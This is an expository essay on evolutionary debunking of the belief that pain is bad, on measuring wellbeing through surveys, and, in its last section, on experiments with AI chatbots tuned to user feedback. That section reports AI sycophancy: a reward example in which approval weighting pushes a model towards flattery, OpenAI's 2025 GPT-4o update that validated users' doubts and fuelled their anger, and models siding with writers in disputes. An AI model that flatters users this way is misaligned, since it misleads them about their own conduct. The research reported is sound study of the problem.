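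The evidence on mismatch therefore has little bearing on this argument. If Veenhoven is right that modern life suits human nature, people's feelings may be good guides to their health and safety, but selection could still have produced the belief that pain is bad whether or not it was true. The example of refined sugar doesn't strengthen the argument either, because it casts doubt on a different belief, that sweet things are good to eat. Doctors can check that belief by studying people's arteries, but no such study could show whether the pleasure of the taste is good.

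New conditions produce more cases in which pleasure or pain doesn't correspond to an effect on fitness, as when people have sex using contraception. People still think the pleasure is good in such cases, but a debunker would expect this too, because an inherited attraction to pleasure would lead them to think so. Their judgment is therefore not clear evidence that their belief was never about fitness.

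### Street's dilemma for realists

The philosopher Sharon Street made the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her target is *realism* about value, the view that some truths about what is good, or what people have reason to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. These attitudes include desires and unreflective feelings as well as considered judgements. Street argues that if realism were true, we would have no reason to trust most of our judgements about value. She therefore rejects realism rather than the belief that pain is bad.

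Street first argues that selection has strongly influenced what people value. People in very different cultures tend to think that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. She thinks selection influenced these judgements indirectly, by acting on simpler tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a response, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help a companion that has groomed it. Once people could reflect and talk, these tendencies influenced their judgements. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different.

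A realist has to say whether selection had any connection with the independent truths about value. Street argues that if it had none, our values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda and drifts wherever the wind and tides take it, so they could match those truths only by luck. A realist might reply that people can reflect on their values and revise them. Street answers that reflection means testing some value judgements against others, so if selection distorted the whole set, people are checking unreliable judgements against other unreliable ones.

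If the realist says there was a connection, the obvious explanation is that ancestors who grasped truths about value left more descendants. Street calls this the *tracking account*. On the rival *adaptive link account*, value judgements helped ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses, much as a reflex makes a hand withdraw from a hot surface. Parents who feel that a crying baby calls for attention will raise more children, whether or not there is an independent truth that babies matter. Street thinks the adaptive link account is better science because it is simpler and clearer, and better explains why people make these judgements and not others.

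A realist could also suggest that our grasp of value is a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics is. Street replies that astrophysics extends older abilities to find out about the physical world. The realist would have to identify an older ability to find out about value and explain how it evolved, which brings back the original problem.

Her claim about how much selection has influenced our values can be challenged. In an earlier paper, *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Kahane points out that values differ greatly between cultures and periods, so evolution is unlikely to explain all of them in a straightforward way. If its influence varies, people should lose confidence in each belief in proportion to that influence, not give up on value altogether. Hopster's *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (2018) also argues that whether such arguments succeed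 depends on the empirical details. But these points do little to defend the belief that pain is bad, which Kahane considers one of the most obvious targets for debunking.

### Street's treatment of pain

Realists often use pain as their best example of something that is bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street answers by asking whether a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is unreflectively inclined to stop it.

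If the realist denies that disliking a sensation is part of what makes it pain, it must be possible to feel pain and enjoy it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation in the leg. He should still let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it seems implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it. A realist who says it does must explain why almost everyone dislikes such sensations, and natural selection explains this without assuming that they are bad.

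If the realist says yes, pain is bad partly because of the creature's attitude toward the sensation. Street takes this to contradict realism and thinks a similar argument works for pleasure.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune replies that Street has refuted a view that realists don't hold. The prominent realists Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit accept that a sensation is painful partly because the person dislikes it or wants to be rid of it. On Skarsaune's definition, realists need only hold that the badness of pain doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or judgements, so a man in agony who judges that his pain isn't bad is mistaken. Skarsaune also accuses Street of treating different mental states as the same. An animal can dislike a sensation, or feel an urge to escape it, without the concepts needed to judge that it is bad.

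This is a good answer to Street's argument about pain, but a realist who agrees that pain involves dislike still faces the original problem of explaining how people know that sensations they dislike are bad for them.

### Why the argument threatens utilitarians

Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever produces the most welfare, counting everyone's equally. This conflicts with the common belief that people may favour themselves and their families. Sidgwick thought pursuing one's own good was just as rational as pursuing everyone's, and never found a way to decide between the two.

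De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use evolution to defend impartiality. They argue that selection explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, which undermines the belief that such favouritism is justified. But they think selection can't explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because ancestors who acted on it would have used food and effort to help strangers. They attribute this belief to reason, which evolved because it solved practical problems but also let people discover truths that don't help them survive.

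Kahane replies that the principle of impartiality has no practical implications until we know what is good for people. Nearly all utilitarians assume that suffering is bad, and evolution explains that belief at least as easily as it explains favouritism towards relatives. So if evolutionary origins discredit favouritism, they also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. Kahane adds that a tendency to put oneself first would have had little or no evolutionary advantage without some idea of what was good for oneself. Selection must therefore have favoured the two together, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer can't easily accept an evolutionary explanation of self-interest but reject one for the belief that pain is bad.

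Some beliefs about welfare might survive the evolutionary argument, but Kahane's examples include the views that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation or of celibate communion with God. A utilitarian who held only such a view would see nothing bad in a toothache except that it distracts from contemplation or communion.

Kahane also doubts that reasoning can justify impartiality if the reasoning starts from attitudes discredited by their evolutionary origins. In his 2011 paper, he imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard isn't special, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Similarly, if our concern for our relatives is discredited by its evolutionary origins, extending that concern to everyone doesn't make it more justified.

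De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated the problem about welfare. They replied that if every theory of welfare were open to debunking, none would have an advantage over the others, and we could choose between them on other grounds. Kahane answers with his cult example, in which members who disagree about what makes their leader great can't just resume their argument after they learn they were brainwashed. In a 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued instead that the belief that pain is bad gave no reproductive advantage, because pain already motivates people by how it feels. But the belief could be a side effect of an aversion that did give an advantage, and its origin would then be just as suspect.

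Crisp (2025), in a paper with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, points out that selection favours some concern for oneself and for one's relatives. It favours neither pure egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only their own good, nor pure impartiality. Evolution therefore gives us little help in choosing between these two principles, which Sidgwick couldn't reconcile.

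Crisp now leans towards impartiality for a different reason. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants give up value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give up their own good for the sake of others. He doubts the first group's rationality more. This comparison may count against egoism, but it relies on our knowing what is valuable, so it does not answer Kahane's objection.

### Did the hatred of pain come first?

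Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer by suggesting that early animals already hated pain before injuries caused it. A chance mutation then made some of them feel pain when injured. Because they hated it, they avoided injury better than their rivals and left more descendants. Kahane and Street instead seem to take it for granted that injuries hurt, and suppose that selection then favoured animals that hated the sensation.

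On this account, natural selection explains why burns hurt but not why anyone minds the pain. A realist can then say that animals hate pain because it is bad, and that its badness is obvious enough for even simple creatures to notice.

Bramble also considers whether hatred of pain and the painfulness of injury evolved together. Animals might have evolved a hatred of one feeling that many dangers produce more easily than a separate aversion to each danger. He admits that this would debunk the belief that pain is bad. But he finds it implausible, because any feeling could then have served this purpose, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred by its nature. A debunker can reply that a creature that evolved to hate a feeling would probably think the feeling deserved it. Bramble answers that people want many things not to happen but don't find them aversive in the way that pain is. But pain has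 to make an animal act at once, which could be why it is so much harder to ignore than other things people dislike.

Even if hatred of pain came first, it may not have been a response to the badness of pain. Mørch's phenomenal powers view could explain why animals were averse to pain before selection favored that aversion, without supposing that they noticed pain was bad. Bramble concedes that an explanation might appeal neither to usefulness nor to badness, but he doesn't pursue this possibility. The history he proposes is also very hard to test, since we can't tell from fossils whether an animal hated a feeling that had nothing to do with injury.

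### Combining objective ethics with a desire theory of welfare

Another defence of de Lazari-Radek and Singer accepts that selection shaped our beliefs about welfare but denies that this makes them unreliable. It combines an objective view of ethics, on which everyone's good matters equally whatever anyone thinks, with a desire theory of welfare, on which what is good for a person depends on what she wants. On this view, pain is bad for a person because she wants it to stop.

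If pain is bad for people because they want to avoid it, then selection made pain bad for them by giving them that desire. If selection had made them want pain instead, pain would have been good for them and they would have believed so. The belief that pain is bad can therefore be true without a lucky coincidence.

People already seem to treat judgements about what is good for someone differently from moral judgements. We would want to know what a burglar cared about before judging whether a life of burglary was good for him, but we don't need to know this to judge that robbing people was wrong.

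A critic can object that the desire theory is a claim about what is good for people, and that its truth does not depend on what anyone wants. If selection made people believe the theory, the debunking argument applies to that belief too. Defenders reply that the belief would have done little to help people survive and reproduce, because desires such as hunger motivate people without it. They think people reached the theory by reasoning from beliefs about particular cases, such as the belief that food is good for those who want it. But selection influenced these beliefs, and Kahane's story about counting grass suggests that reasoning from suspect beliefs does not make those beliefs reliable.

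Utilitarians who adopt the mixed view also face the problems of desire theories, such as Parfit's case of the addict with a guaranteed supply. They might avoid this problem by counting only what people would want if they were fully informed. But selection shaped people's actual desires, not the ones they would have with full information, so this change would weaken the explanation of why our beliefs about welfare are true.

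### Skarsaune's argument by cases

Skarsaune argues that evolution creates no special problem for realists whether or not pain is bad, and he does not try to prove that it is.

Suppose first that pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad. According to Skarsaune, selection made people value things like nourishing food and their children's welfare by making these things enjoyable. They are then good at least because people enjoy them, so the belief that they are good is true. This does not require truths about value to have influenced selection. Skarsaune calls this a "pre-established harmony", because the same process that produced the beliefs also produced the pleasures that make them true.

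Now suppose that pleasure is not usually good, or pain not usually bad. Then many common beliefs are false. For example, people may be wrong to think that a headache gives them a reason to take an aspirin, or that it is better to have root-canal surgery with an anaesthetic. But they would be wrong wherever these beliefs came from, so the fact that evolution could have misled us here is no objection to realism.

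Skarsaune admits that selection may have influenced other values more directly, such as the urge to retaliate, but he thinks people find those values easier to reject. Christian ethics, for example, teaches people not to retaliate, while hardly anyone can avoid thinking that a broken leg is bad.

The cult example shows the limits of this reply. A member could say that if the leader is great, the brainwashing led him to the truth, and if the leader isn't great, his admiration would be mistaken whatever had caused it. Both statements are correct, but neither gives him a reason to go on admiring the leader. Similarly, Skarsaune shows that realism is compatible with evolution, but not that pain is bad.

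Kahane makes a similar point about using Skarsaune's argument to defend utilitarianism. A utilitarian would have to add that we may take for granted that pain is bad. Some philosophers think this is legitimate, because we also have to trust some of our perceptions to show that our senses are reliable. But then a parent may also take for granted that her own children have a special claim on her, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument against favouritism fails.

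### The appeal to introspection

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu thinks people can check the value of their feelings by introspection. He argues that they can recognise the goodness of pleasure in the same way that they recognise the brightness of an experience of lemon yellow, by attending to it. He contrasts introspection with the emotions behind many moral beliefs, which he considers unreliable because they lead people to disagree so widely. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, another philosopher, goes further and identifies goodness and badness with felt qualities of experience. On her view, someone who feels pain is directly aware of its badness.

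If this works, the belief that pain is bad has the independent support it lacks according to the debunking argument. This would also help utilitarians more than Skarsaune's reply does, because it does not protect favouritism. A father can learn by introspection what his headache is like, but not that his daughter matters more than his neighbour's daughter. Evolution could then undermine his belief that his daughter matters more without undermining his belief that the headache is bad.

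Kahane finds it plausible that pain is bad because of how it feels, but he does not think this settles whether evolution undermines the belief that pain is bad. A woman may know by introspection that she is in pain and what it is like without knowing in the same way that it is bad. Evolution could have given her an accurate awareness of her pain and an unsupported belief about its value. The badness of pain differs from the brightness of yellow, which is simply part of how yellow looks, because badness is supposed to give her a reason to act.

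Rawlette avoids this gap by identifying badness with the feeling itself. Her view fits best with the theory that valence is a felt quality. If valence is instead a command, introspection may reveal only a strong urge to make the pain stop. If valence represents something as bad, introspection may reveal what the pain represents but not whether the representation is accurate.

### Deciding what to do when unsure that pain is bad

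Someone who rejects all these replies might conclude that she has no reason to prevent pain. Mogensen and MacAskill argue in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty* (2022) that she should still have some confidence that pain is bad. Debunking arguments are controversial, and if her confidence fell to zero, no future evidence could restore it.

They recommend choosing the option with the highest *expected choice-worthiness*. Each moral theory gives every option a score for how choice-worthy it is, and the person averages these scores, giving more weight to the theories she finds more likely. This assumes that scores from different theories are on a common scale, which some philosophers dispute.

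In one example, a villain will electrocute two people unless a woman electrocutes a third. Under utilitarianism, electrocuting one person to spare two scores 25 and refusing scores 5. Under a rights-based theory that forbids harming the one person, the scores are reversed. If pain is neither good nor bad, nobody is harmed and both options score 15 under either theory.

At first, the woman has 70% confidence in the rights-based theory and 99% confidence that pain is bad. Refusing wins by 18.96 to 11.04. Evolutionary arguments then reduce her confidence in the rights-based theory to 30% and raise her confidence in utilitarianism to 70%. They also reduce her confidence that pain is bad to 30%. Her decision now looks like this:

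| Possibility | Her confidence | Score for electrocuting one | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-based theory is true and pain is bad | 9% | 5 | 25 |
| Utilitarianism is true and pain is bad | 21% | 25 | 5 |
| Rights-based theory is true and pain is neutral | 21% | 15 | 15 |
| Utilitarianism is true and pain is neutral | 49% | 15 | 15 |
| Weighted average | | 16.2 | 13.8 |

Electrocuting one person wins, although she thinks pain is probably not bad. The two possibilities on which pain is neutral add the same amount to both options, so they can't affect which one comes out ahead. If q is her confidence that pain is bad, electrocuting wins by

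q × (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20) = 8q.

The margin is 2.4 when q is 30% and only 0.08 when q is 1%. More doubt about pain shrinks the margin, but electrocuting remains the better option unless q falls to zero.

This changes if the rights-based theory objects to electrocuting people without their consent even when it does them no harm. Mogensen and MacAskill represent this by changing the theory's scores when pain is neutral to 10 for electrocuting and 20 for refusing. Doubt about pain now gives more weight to a possibility that favours refusing. The margin in favour of electrocuting becomes

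8q − 0.3 × 10 × (1 − q) = 11q − 3.

If her confidence that pain is bad (q) is 30%, electrocuting still ranks slightly higher than refusing, by 15.15 to 14.85. At 10%, refusing ranks higher, by 15.95 to 14.05. The ranking reverses when q falls below 3/11, or about 27%.

The woman's increased confidence in utilitarianism depends on the claim that evolution undermines rival views more than it undermines utilitarianism. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that this could be true even if utilitarianism also developed from evolved attitudes, because its rivals stay closer to those attitudes. If a defender of rights can show that evolution doesn't undermine the rival views more, the woman should go back to her original view and refuse.

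Mogensen and MacAskill argue that if debunking makes someone less confident that pain is bad, that person should become more confident that it is neutral, not that it is good. This matters for utilitarians because confidence that pain is good would cancel out an equal amount of confidence that it is bad. Mogensen and MacAskill draw a comparison with having an odd number of hairs on one's left shin. Most of us assume this is neither good nor bad, because that is the simplest view and we have no reason to think otherwise.

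Doubt about whether pain is bad matters more when relieving pain means giving up something else of value. Suppose a hospital can open a pain clinic worth 60 units if pain is bad, or offer a treatment worth 50 units if longer life is good. With 99% confidence in both beliefs, the clinic has the higher expected value, 59.4 to 49.5. If confidence that pain is bad falls to 30%, the treatment has the higher expected value, 49.5 to 18. But evolution also explains why people want to live longer. If that also lowers confidence that longer life is good to 30%, the clinic again has the higher expected value, 18 to 15.

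## From feelings to survey answers

A hospital deciding whether to open a pain clinic needs to know how much pain its patients are in, and the only practical way to find out is to ask them. Even if pain is bad and tracks injury perfectly, their answers could mislead the hospital, because each patient has to recall the pain, sum it up in one number and decide what the number means. Questions about happiness raise the same problems, and questions about a whole life make them worse.

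### Moments, memories and whole lives

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises national statistical offices on how to ask such questions. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) distinguishes affect from *life evaluation*, a person's considered judgement of their life, and from *eudaimonia*, which includes a sense that what one does is worthwhile. The wordings below come from the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025).

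| What the survey measures | The question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Affect at one moment | "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?", in a diary of the day | −3 to +3 |
| Affect remembered from yesterday | How much of the day the person felt happy, worried, calm or sad | 0 to 10 |
| Pain remembered over a week | "Over the past 7 days, how would you rate your pain on average?" | 0 to 10 |
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" | 0 to 10 |

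The diary question comes closest to the feeling because people answer it soon after each activity. Researchers can get even closer with *experience sampling*, in which a device prompts people at random moments to say how they feel.

In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found that people judge a past pain largely by its worst point and its end, rather than by simply adding up its moments. Suppose a man has ten minutes of pain at level 8, and a woman has the same ten minutes followed by five more at level 4. She has more pain in total, but if each of them remembers the average of the worst and last levels, he will rate his pain at 8 and she will rate hers at 6.

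Life satisfaction is a judgement, and people may form it on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, describe an experiment in which researchers asked students how satisfied they were with life and how often they went on dates. The correlation between the answers was 0.1 when the life question came first and 0.7 when the dating question came first. They also cite a well-known finding that people report more satisfaction on sunny days, but in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable effect of the weather in the answers of about a million Americans.

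The OECD advises surveyors to ask about life satisfaction near the start, before questions about income or politics. It also warns that people give higher answers by telephone than face to face. In an annex, the OECD (2025) explains why it dropped questions about yesterday's feelings from the short set it recommends for most household surveys. A person's yesterday may have been unusual, so these questions need at least 2,000 respondents, which is too expensive for many surveys. The OECD kept life satisfaction and added the question about pain. A hedonist might regret the change, since the main question in the set has people judge their lives rather than report a feeling.

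### When the meaning of a 7 changes

In 2015 a man rates his life satisfaction at 7. His income then doubles, he recovers from a long illness and he marries happily. In 2025 he answers 7 again. His satisfaction may have risen and then returned to its old level, as it would in the models with a moving reference point. Or he may be more satisfied than he was, but now expect more of a life before he calls it a 7. Economists call this *rescaling*. The two answers alone can't show which has happened.

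In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) try to separate the two using people's ratings of their past lives. Suppose the man says in 2025 that his life in 2015 was a 5. If he remembers it correctly, the same life was a 7 on his old scale and is a 5 on his new one. His scale has shifted by two points, so his present 7 would have been a 9 in 2015. The correction is harder if his scale has also stretched, so that each step now covers a larger difference in satisfaction.

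Average reported happiness in the United States has barely changed since the mid-twentieth century, despite great economic growth. After correcting for rescaling, Prati and Senik find that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, in line with income, health and education. Rescaling can also work in the other direction, and in an earlier version of their paper they use it to explain why Ukrainians report about as much life satisfaction as they did before the war. Someone whose neighbours have lost their homes may rate her life a 7 when she would once have rated the same life a 5.

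The method's main weakness is that it depends on memory. Kimball and Willis mention studies in which people enjoyed a holiday less than they had expected, but later remembered enjoying it about as much as they had expected. The man in the example may rate 2015 at 5 because he assumes he must have been unhappy when he was sick and single. In a 2022 paper, Prati and Senik themselves found that happy people tend to overstate how much their lives have improved. Most Americans say they are happy, so this bias could make the correction too large.

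There is also direct evidence against large rescaling. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *shifts in subjective well being scales*, describes a 2020 study by the same two economists. Germans who had reported their satisfaction for years chose which of nine simple graphs best showed how it had changed. Their choices closely matched their earlier reports. If the scale had been moving steadily, people with flat reports should have tended to choose a rising line.

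Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking people to rate the lives of imaginary characters, as *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes. If the man gave the same fictional plumber a 6 in 2015 and a 4 in 2025, his standards have probably risen. This assumes he judges the plumber by the standards he applies to himself. Current evidence suggests some rescaling is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

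### Bond and Lang's argument about averages

Even if everyone always used the scale in the same way, the answers might not show which of two groups is happier on average. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, start from the fact that the answers are *ordinal*, which means they rank feelings without measuring how far apart those feelings are.

In one of their examples, 20% of group A say they are very happy, 25% pretty happy and 55% not too happy. The figures for group B are 15%, 30% and 55%. Group A's answers are happier, but group B has the higher average happiness if, as economists usually assume, people's underlying happiness follows a bell curve with fixed borders between the three answers. With borders at 0 and 1, the averages are −0.18 for group A and −0.14 for group B. Group A has more people at the top and just as many at the bottom, so its curve must be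 wider, which also places its unhappiest people further down.

The problem is more general than this example. Suppose one group's curve has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The first group is happier on this scale. But if only the order of feelings is known, a researcher could just as well replace each person's happiness x with eˣ. Everyone stays in the same order, but differences among very happy people now count for more. For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

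e^(μ + σ²/2).

This is 2.06 for the first group and 2.72 for the second, so the ranking has reversed. If the group with the higher average also has the wider curve, stretching the unhappy end of the scale instead can reverse the ranking. The ranking is safe from such reversals only if the groups have exactly equal spreads, which real groups practically never do. In the published version, Bond and Lang (2019) reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research, using transformations they considered plausible.

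Bond and Lang allow that researchers could draw conclusions from the answers if they agreed on the shape of the distribution. For example, if a small share of people are far more miserable than a bell curve implies, then economic growth did make Americans happier on average, and American women became happier relative to men. Both conclusions contradict the usual findings.

### Replies to Bond and Lang

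Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, accept that such reversals are possible and ask how uneven the scale would have to be to produce them. They measure unevenness from 0, where all the steps on the scale are equal, to 1, where a single step covers the whole range of feeling. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to space the numbers 0 to 10 along a line according to how far apart they had taken them to be. The average unevenness was about 0.17 among those who passed the checks on attention and understanding. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, though placing the numbers at random would give only about 0.3.

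They then re-analysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results could change sign if any order-preserving scale were allowed, but only about 25% could if the scale's unevenness had to be plausible. The roughly 40% that can't change sign on any order-preserving scale are cases where, for example, unemployed people are less likely than others to answer above any given number from 1 to 9. Comparisons of effect sizes are much less robust. A researcher can be fairly confident that unemployment lowers satisfaction, but not about how much extra income would make up for it.

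Other economists compare groups by their medians instead of their averages, because stretching the scale never changes which group's middle person is happier. But the median doesn't reflect how strong other people's feelings are. If the most miserable tenth of a country became twice as miserable, its median would stay the same.

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tests whether people's survey answers predict what they do next. It uses about 700,000 observations from Germany, Britain and Australia, with some of the data covering more than thirty years. The less satisfied people were with their home, partner or job one year, the more likely they were to have left by the next. People less satisfied with their health were more likely to go to hospital. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly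 Predictive of Their Behavior*, people who rated their job satisfaction at 2 out of 7 had a 25% chance of quitting, compared with 10% for those who rated it at 6.

In nine of twelve comparisons, this single number predicted the action better than a set of facts that included income, education and marital status. Some margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, satisfaction explained 9.1% of the variation and the social and economic facts explained 8.9%, with the same controls included in both figures.

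The chance of leaving also fell by roughly the same amount with each step up the scale. Kaiser and Oswald take this as a sign that people space the numbers fairly evenly. It is good evidence that the answers carry information, which Bond and Lang never denied. They compare happiness answers to exam marks, which predict later earnings although nobody thinks a mark of 80 shows twice the knowledge of a 40. A straight line between answers and actions shows even spacing only if the chance of leaving also rises evenly with dissatisfaction. If people put up with a bad job until it becomes unbearable, an uneven scale could produce the same line. Leaving a job also shows only that a person wanted to go, and they may not be better off elsewhere.

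### Happiness as a response to news

Suppose that researchers solved all these problems and found that happiness in a country had really risen. Kimball and Willis argue that this would still not show how much better people's lives had become. They distinguish happiness, which is how good people feel at a given time, from *utility*, the extent to which people get what they want, as shown by their choices. Their theory is that

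happiness = elation + baseline mood.

Elation is a brief response to news about how well a person's life as a whole will go. Baseline mood lasts longer and depends on the person's circumstances.

Suppose a woman's circumstances are worth 5 units a year to her until she unexpectedly gets a job she wanted, and 8 units a year from then on. Her happiness is her baseline mood of 6 plus her elation, which equals the improvement since the year before. Her happiness is therefore 6 before she gets the job, 9 in the year she gets it and 6 again afterwards, although she still values the job just as much.

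On this theory, a short rise in reported happiness shows that people have had good news, and its size gives some idea of how much they care about it. A town's happiness may jump when it gets a hospital and then fall back, even though the hospital is still useful. A lasting rise suggests that baseline mood has improved. Kimball and Willis treat baseline mood, like health, as one of several things people want and will sometimes give up for others. For example, parents may work for years at a gruelling job to send their children to college, and would make the same choice again.

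Happiness can also stay steady during great progress. Unlike Robson and Robalino, Kimball and Willis predict that a steady rise in income brings no elation if everyone expected it.

Prati and Senik explain the flat American figures by arguing that Americans became more satisfied but the scale did not show it. Kimball and Willis argue instead that Americans' feelings actually stayed about the same while their lives improved. The difference matters a great deal to a hedonist, because if Kimball and Willis are right, fifty years of growth added little to welfare except by lengthening lives.

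Kimball and Willis's evidence that lives improved comes from choices. Millions of people leave poor countries for rich ones, often losing status and leaving friends behind, and few of those who bring their families seem to regret it. Kimball and Willis also ask whether a parent whose newborn had to be adopted would choose today's world for the child or the world of fifty years ago. These are good reasons to think that people prefer modern conditions. Concluding that modern conditions are better for people requires assuming that informed preferences are the right measure of welfare, which hedonists deny.

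The same disagreement affects how economists read particular findings. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that Germans with long commutes were less satisfied with life, and concluded that people misjudge what a long commute will do to them. Kimball and Willis reply that commuters may knowingly accept a worse mood in return for a better house. They suggest looking for regret in such cases, since people who make a systematic mistake should tend to wish they had chosen differently.

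### Whether selection biased people's judgements of their own lives

Natural selection might have distorted people's judgements of their own wellbeing as well as their feelings. Dézèque's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *The influence of evolution on subjective well-being* (2022), extends the worry behind debunking arguments to these judgements. For example, a flattering view of one's life could have helped an ancestor persevere after failures, whether or not it was true.

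Dézèque describes several ways people can go wrong when they judge their lives and report on them. They can fail to perceive a feeling clearly, as a short-sighted person fails to see a distant car. They can perceive it clearly but apply an odd standard, so that one person takes a slightly cheerful mood as proof of a good life and another ignores it. They can also judge a life to be poor although it meets all their own requirements, or judge it correctly and then misreport it. He counts something as a mistake only if it is one by the person's own standards, so a woman who enjoys sweets that will harm her heart is not mistaken about how much she enjoys them.

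This shows that evolved bias is possible, but Dézèque's conclusions are mostly sceptical. In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most people have unrealistically positive views of themselves. Dézèque uses simulations to argue that this is far from obvious. One problem with their claim is that most people can truly be above average. If four people's true satisfaction is 8 and a fifth person's is 3, the average is 7, and four of the five are right to say they are above it. He also argues that hedonic adaptation doesn't show that evolution has misled people about their wellbeing, and that there are limits to how far selection could have made a neutral sensation seem bad.

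A bias would matter most for comparisons. Dézèque mentions poor fishermen in Bangladesh who report about as much wellbeing as rich Westerners, which might suggest that wealth does little for happiness. If everyone overrates their life by one point, the two groups are still equally happy, though less happy than they say. The comparison fails only if the bias is stronger in one group, and there is no particular reason to expect that from a tendency all humans inherited.

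## Experiments on AI systems tuned to how users feel

Companies that run AI chatbots also collect reports of how people feel, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each answer. These companies can use the reports to change what people encounter next, whereas a statistical office only records them. This can produce a conversation partner unlike any that human ancestors met, one that is available at any hour, never gets bored and usually takes the user's side. Several research groups have run randomised trials, some lasting weeks, of how people respond.

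### From approval to flattery

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. Each answer receives a score, which serves as the reward, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

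Suppose a man asks an AI model whether an angry message he sent to his sister was fair. A frank answer scores 0.5 for user approval and 0.8 on everything else, while a flattering answer scores 0.9 and 0.6. If approval makes up a tenth of the total, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.77 to 0.63. If approval makes up four tenths, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody intended it.

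Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily *sycophancy*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the clicks may not have been the main cause.

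OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

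Milder sycophancy was already common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had decided against the writer in every post, but on average the models' responses supported the writer in 51% of them.

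### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how friendly a chatbot was and followed its users for four weeks. They used Llama 3.1, whose inner workings researchers can modify, and adjusted its internal activity to produce more or less *relationship-seeking* behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They made five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (extremely warm), so they could study the effects of different doses, as in a drug trial.

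The main trial included 2,028 British adults, who talked to a randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot had access to their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a month of use or a single conversation, so comparisons between those two groups are weaker evidence than comparisons between versions.

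The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Average lead of warm versions over cold ones | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points, not significant | No clear change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose with all versions, slightly faster with warm ones |
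| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points | Fell with all versions, slightly faster with warm ones |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Compared only at the end, allowing for the level at the start |

The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank because people tired of them and came to like the cold versions more, at about the same rate. A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would therefore estimate the advantage of warmth at almost three times what it is in the twentieth conversation.

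Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as a split between liking and wanting, like the one Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. The evidence for wanting is less direct. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, and someone can be sad to lose something without craving it. When the study ended, people could spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. The odds of this were about twice as high as after a single conversation, but on average people said goodbye to warm and cold versions at similar rates.

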